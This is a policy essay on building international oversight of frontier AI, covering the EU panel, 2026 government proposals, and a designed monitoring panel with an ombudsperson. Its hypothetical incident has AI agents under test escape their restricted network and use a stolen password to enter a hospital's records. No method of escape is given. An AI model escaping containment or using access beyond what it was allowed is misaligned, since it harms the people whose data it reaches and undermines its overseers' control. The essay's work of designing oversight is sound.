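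The other reason is that an adviser has to be free to argue that an inspection method might miss something. If the same person had already used that method to clear a country, admitting the flaw would mean reopening the case. Advisers can also speculate about what a technology may soon make possible, whereas the same speculation from an inspector would sound like an accusation.

The EU's arrangement mixes the two roles a little. The Commission can appoint members of its scientific panel to evaluate a model, and must then consider whether those members can still do their other panel work impartially. This overlap may be unavoidable for now because so few people can test frontier models.

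| | EU scientific panel | International AI Safety Report | IAEA inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | 60 outside experts | A chair and the writers the chair selects | Full-time staff |
| What they check against | The EU AI Act | Nothing, since they assess research | Each state's agreement with the agency |
| What they can see | Company records, if the AI Office agrees to request them | Mainly published research | Declared sites, accounts and samples |
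| What happens next | The AI Office decides on an alert within two weeks | Governments may use the report or ignore it | The Board of Governors considers the findings |

### What governments have proposed

By September 2026, a fair number of governments wanted more than a panel that summarises research. The leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, including Germany, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. They also asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deploying a model and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. The United States,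 China and the United Kingdom did not sign at the launch. Hallas (2026) notes in *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that the call echoes Anthropic's earlier proposal for a global AI body.

In November six governments and ten companies signed a declaration in Paris, reproduced in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a standard format for publishing non-sensitive findings, and a public repository for testing tools and results. They also accepted "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" overseen by national authorities.

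The UK made its own proposal at the end of the month. Andy Burnham, the prime minister, wants the G20 countries to agree a "Manchester Compact" when Britain holds the group's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) calls the compact's four parts guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check whether developers are managing those risks. And AI should serve science and medicine and stay out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

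The third part is the most relevant here, but the announcement leaves open who would choose the experts, what they could see and whether anyone would have to act on their findings. Burnham offered companies and other countries the help of the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The institute is independent of the companies it tests but belongs to the British government. Other governments may hesitate to rely on it for the same reason that none of them would rely on British staff to inspect its own reactors.

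Canada has gone furthest towards a separate organisation. It has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and its AI minister, Evan Solomon, has discussed a safety organisation with counterparts abroad (The Canadian Press, *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, 2026). Solomon told reporters on 3 December that something needed to be set up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026). The proposed board's name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Mark Carney, now Canada's prime minister, once chaired. The Financial Stability Board's members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators. If Canada copied it closely, officials would review one another's countries, which is peer review rather than independent monitoring.

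| Proposal | What it would create | What outside experts would do |
|---|---|---|
| September 2026 call | Possibly an international institution for standards and verification | Test models before deployment, with sufficient access |
| Paris declaration | A common evaluation framework and a shared repository | Evaluate developers under national authorities |
| Manchester Compact | An agreement among G20 countries | Check that developers manage their risks |
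| Technology Stability Board | An international board on AI safety | Still open |

An older idea would avoid sending foreign inspectors into companies. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organisation that would certify national regulators, much as the UN's aviation agency audits how countries oversee their airlines. A country would keep its own rules and inspectors, and the organisation would check whether they met an agreed minimum. Members could then refuse to import AI products from countries without a certificate. Outside experts would have a narrower job, examining the regulator's work and not the model. That protects secrets well, but the organisation might miss a great deal if a competent regulator chose not to look hard at an important national company.

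### A panel and an ombudsperson

These pieces could fit together in a single design. Suppose that 20 countries, as many as signed the September call, set up a monitoring panel of 15 experts, with a small staff of inspectors and an ombudsperson. Each country passes a law that requires developers to test a model before release and before giving it access to outside networks, keep complete logs, report serious incidents within 72 hours, and leave employees free to complain. The panel checks whether developers comply, but does not decide whether a model is good for the world.

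| Choice | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | After an open call, five scientists and retired judges put forward two candidates for each seat, and the states elect one by secret ballot | Somebody can reject weak candidates, the states still have a choice, and no state has a veto |
| Term | One term of six years, with about half the seats changing every three years | Nobody has to please the people who decide on a second term, and experienced members always remain |
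| Outside work | No work for AI developers, and no shares in them, during the term and for two years afterwards | A lifetime ban would put off specialists who have few other employers |
| Triggers | A company's incident report, a request from any member state, a complaint that the ombudsperson finds credible, or a vote of five panel members | No single office can prevent an inquiry |
| Access | The national regulator orders the company to open its records, staff inspectors examine them on site, and every panel member who votes may read the evidence in a secure room | Inspectors need legal powers, and nobody should have to vote on evidence they cannot see |
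| Reporting | A factual note within 30 days and a full report within 90, after the company and its government have had ten days to comment | They can correct errors and point out secrets, but the panel decides what to publish |
| Default | A temporary safeguard takes effect after ten days unless two-thirds of the member states vote against it | A few reluctant governments cannot block it by doing nothing |
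| Money | Developers pay a levy, fixed by formula three years ahead | Neither a state nor a company can cut the budget after a harsh report |

Under the default rule, a safeguard would take effect unless enough members voted to stop it, much as the sanctions Ombudsperson's recommendations do. With 20 members, stopping one would take 14 votes. The rule should cover only a short list of measures, such as extra monitoring, an outside test or a ban on network access, and each should lapse after 90 days unless the national regulator extends it. These limits are needed because governments would be right to refuse to join if 15 unelected people could shut down a company indefinitely.

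The levy is the most debatable choice. A company that pays for its own monitor can look like the monitor's customer. But the formula prevents the company from withholding payment, and the UN's experience suggests that relying on governments to pay on time is worse.

The ombudsperson has a single six-year employment contract and chooses the office's staff. Three kinds of people can complain:

- **Employees**, who may know about a problem before anyone else and risk their careers by revealing it.
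- **People affected by an AI system**, such as patients whose records an AI agent has copied.
- **States**, for example if an incident at a foreign company has damaged something in their territory, or if the panel has refused to open an inquiry that they requested.

The ombudsperson decides whether a complaint is credible, investigates how the company treated the complainant and recommends a remedy. The company does not have to follow the recommendation but must reply publicly within 30 days. The office passes the substance of a complaint to the panel but withholds the complainant's name unless they consent. The office is separate from the panel so that an employee can talk to someone before deciding whether to start an international inquiry. If the people affected want to negotiate compensation, a mediator from outside both bodies handles the talks.

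### One incident from start to finish

In a hypothetical incident resembling the Hugging Face break-in, a developer in a member country is testing a team of AI agents.

**Day 1.** The agents get out of their restricted network and use a stolen password to enter a hospital group's records in another member country. Engineers stop them that night. The engineers' manager decides the breach was an ordinary security fault.

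**Day 4.** The 72-hour deadline passes without a report. The hospital has noticed an intrusion but does not know where it came from.

**Day 9.** An engineer contacts the ombudsperson after the manager asks them to leave the episode out of a safety log. The ombudsperson's office asks for the time of the break-in and compares it with the hospital's records.

**Day 14.** The times match. The ombudsperson tells the panel what happened but not who complained, and the panel opens an inquiry.

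**On day 16**, the national regulator orders the company to preserve its records, and the inspectors start reading them on site. They find that the company connected the agents to an outside network without running the required test.

On day 44, the panel publishes its factual note. It describes the break-in, the missed deadline and the missing test, but leaves out how the agents escaped, because someone could copy the method. The panel recommends that the model have no outside network access until independent testers have checked its containment.

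**Day 54.** The developer's government has asked the other members to vote against the safeguard. The government has nine of the 14 votes it needs, so the safeguard takes effect and the national regulator enforces it.

On day 104, the full report appears, with the company's objections beside the panel's findings. The ombudsperson has meanwhile recommended that the company pay for informing the patients, and the company agrees in its public reply.

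Under the rule that governed the Security Council's sanctions list before 2011, a single government could have blocked the result on day 54. Under the EU's procedure, 31 experts would have had to vote for an alert, and the law's exemption for testing before release might have left the AI Office with little to enforce.

The example also shows two weaknesses in the design. Imposing the safeguard took 54 days, and the agents could have done far more damage in that time if the engineers had not stopped them. An international panel is too slow for an emergency, so the national regulator needs the power to act on the same day. The inquiry also depended on one engineer. If only six people knew about the log, the manager could probably guess who had complained, however careful the ombudsperson was. If the engineer had stayed silent, the hospital could still have complained, but neither it nor the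 panel would have known which company to investigate.

### Which objections can design answer?

Good rules can do a lot to prevent leaks and ease the shortage of independent experts. They can help somewhat with the problems posed by sovereignty and military work, but very little with countries that refuse to join.

**Leaks.** A monitor that collected every developer's test results and model weights in one place would be an attractive target for spies. It can avoid this by leaving the material with the companies. Inspectors can run tests on a company's own computers, take notes in a secure room and leave without copies. The EU already limits who may see company documents and for how long. The design above requires 15 voters to see the evidence instead of three specialists, which raises the risk of a leak. But far more employees at any large AI company can already see such material.

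**Experts without industry ties.** The EU found 60 people who met its rules. Most work at universities, and the rest in public bodies, independent research or civil society, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. That is enough for one panel, but there may not be enough experts for several. Bengio is a member of the EU's panel, co-chairs the UN AI Panel, chaired the International AI Safety Report and signed the Paris declaration for LawZero, a non-profit organisation. If a few people lead most of the panels, agreement between those panels is weaker evidence than it looks. Panels would have more candidates if they paid members, published their declarations of interest and accepted former employees of AI companies, who could stay out of cases about their old employers. Inspectors are harder to find because they need current technical skills that companies will pay far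 more for.

The United States rejects global governance of AI. In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, argued that governments should treat AI mainly as an opportunity and proposed "innovation sovereignty" in place of global governance, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the country totally rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that nothing justified pausing development or creating new structures of global governance, and that countries should make their own rules, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına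 karşı olduklarını belirtti*.

A serious argument against an international panel is that most of the leading AI companies are American, so the panel would let countries with few such companies slow down an industry on which the United States expects its future strength to depend. Elected governments can also reasonably claim that they should decide how much risk their people accept.

Certifying national regulators would partly answer the argument, because the United States would write its own rules and send its own inspectors. This fits what Kratsios asked for better than an agency with powers of entry. But somebody would still have to judge whether the American regulator was good enough. The present administration would probably call that global governance too, and no voting rule will persuade a government that objects to being judged at all.

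Politics may change a monitoring body's access more than design does. Uuk, summarising Financial Times reporting, writes that Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, saw a chance to discuss global AI governance with Democrats after they won both chambers of Congress in November, though it would take time. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, went to the UN in September to ask for oversight. Their support would make access easier to arrange, but it does not prove that the oversight would be good, since large companies can bear the cost of compliance more easily than smaller rivals.

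**Military AI.** Governments have kept military AI out of the UN AI Panel's mandate, and they would surely demand the same of a body with inspectors. Companies and governments might then call a model military to avoid a monitor's questions. Nuclear agreements offer a partial answer. Under the IAEA's standard agreement, a state may withdraw material from inspection for certain military purposes, such as submarine reactors, but it must tell the agency and make arrangements with it. An AI agreement could likewise require a government to declare that it had withdrawn a particular model from inspection, without requiring it to explain what the model was for. Civilian versions of the model would stay under inspection. This would limit abuse of the exemption, but outsiders would still not know what armed forces were doing with AI, including with the systems that could do the most harm.

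**States and companies that stay outside.** China may be easier to bring in than the United States. It does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But accepting oversight in principle does not mean China would admit inspectors, and it did not sign the September call. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed the Paris declaration on the first day, but Google and Meta did not.

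Member countries have some influence over companies elsewhere, because those companies want to sell to them. The EU could question OpenAI and Anthropic, although both are American, because they offer their models in Europe. Twenty countries could agree to bar any company from selling a frontier model in their markets unless it opens the relevant records to inspection. That would work best if the EU acted as a bloc, because a company can give up a small market more easily than Europe's.

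Even so, it would cover only companies that want to sell there. A developer that uses its best model only in-house, or a laboratory that works only for its own government, loses nothing by staying away. Anyone can also download the weights of an openly released model and run them outside the developer's control. In any of these cases, the panel would hear about an incident only from the victims, and might never find out whose system had caused it.
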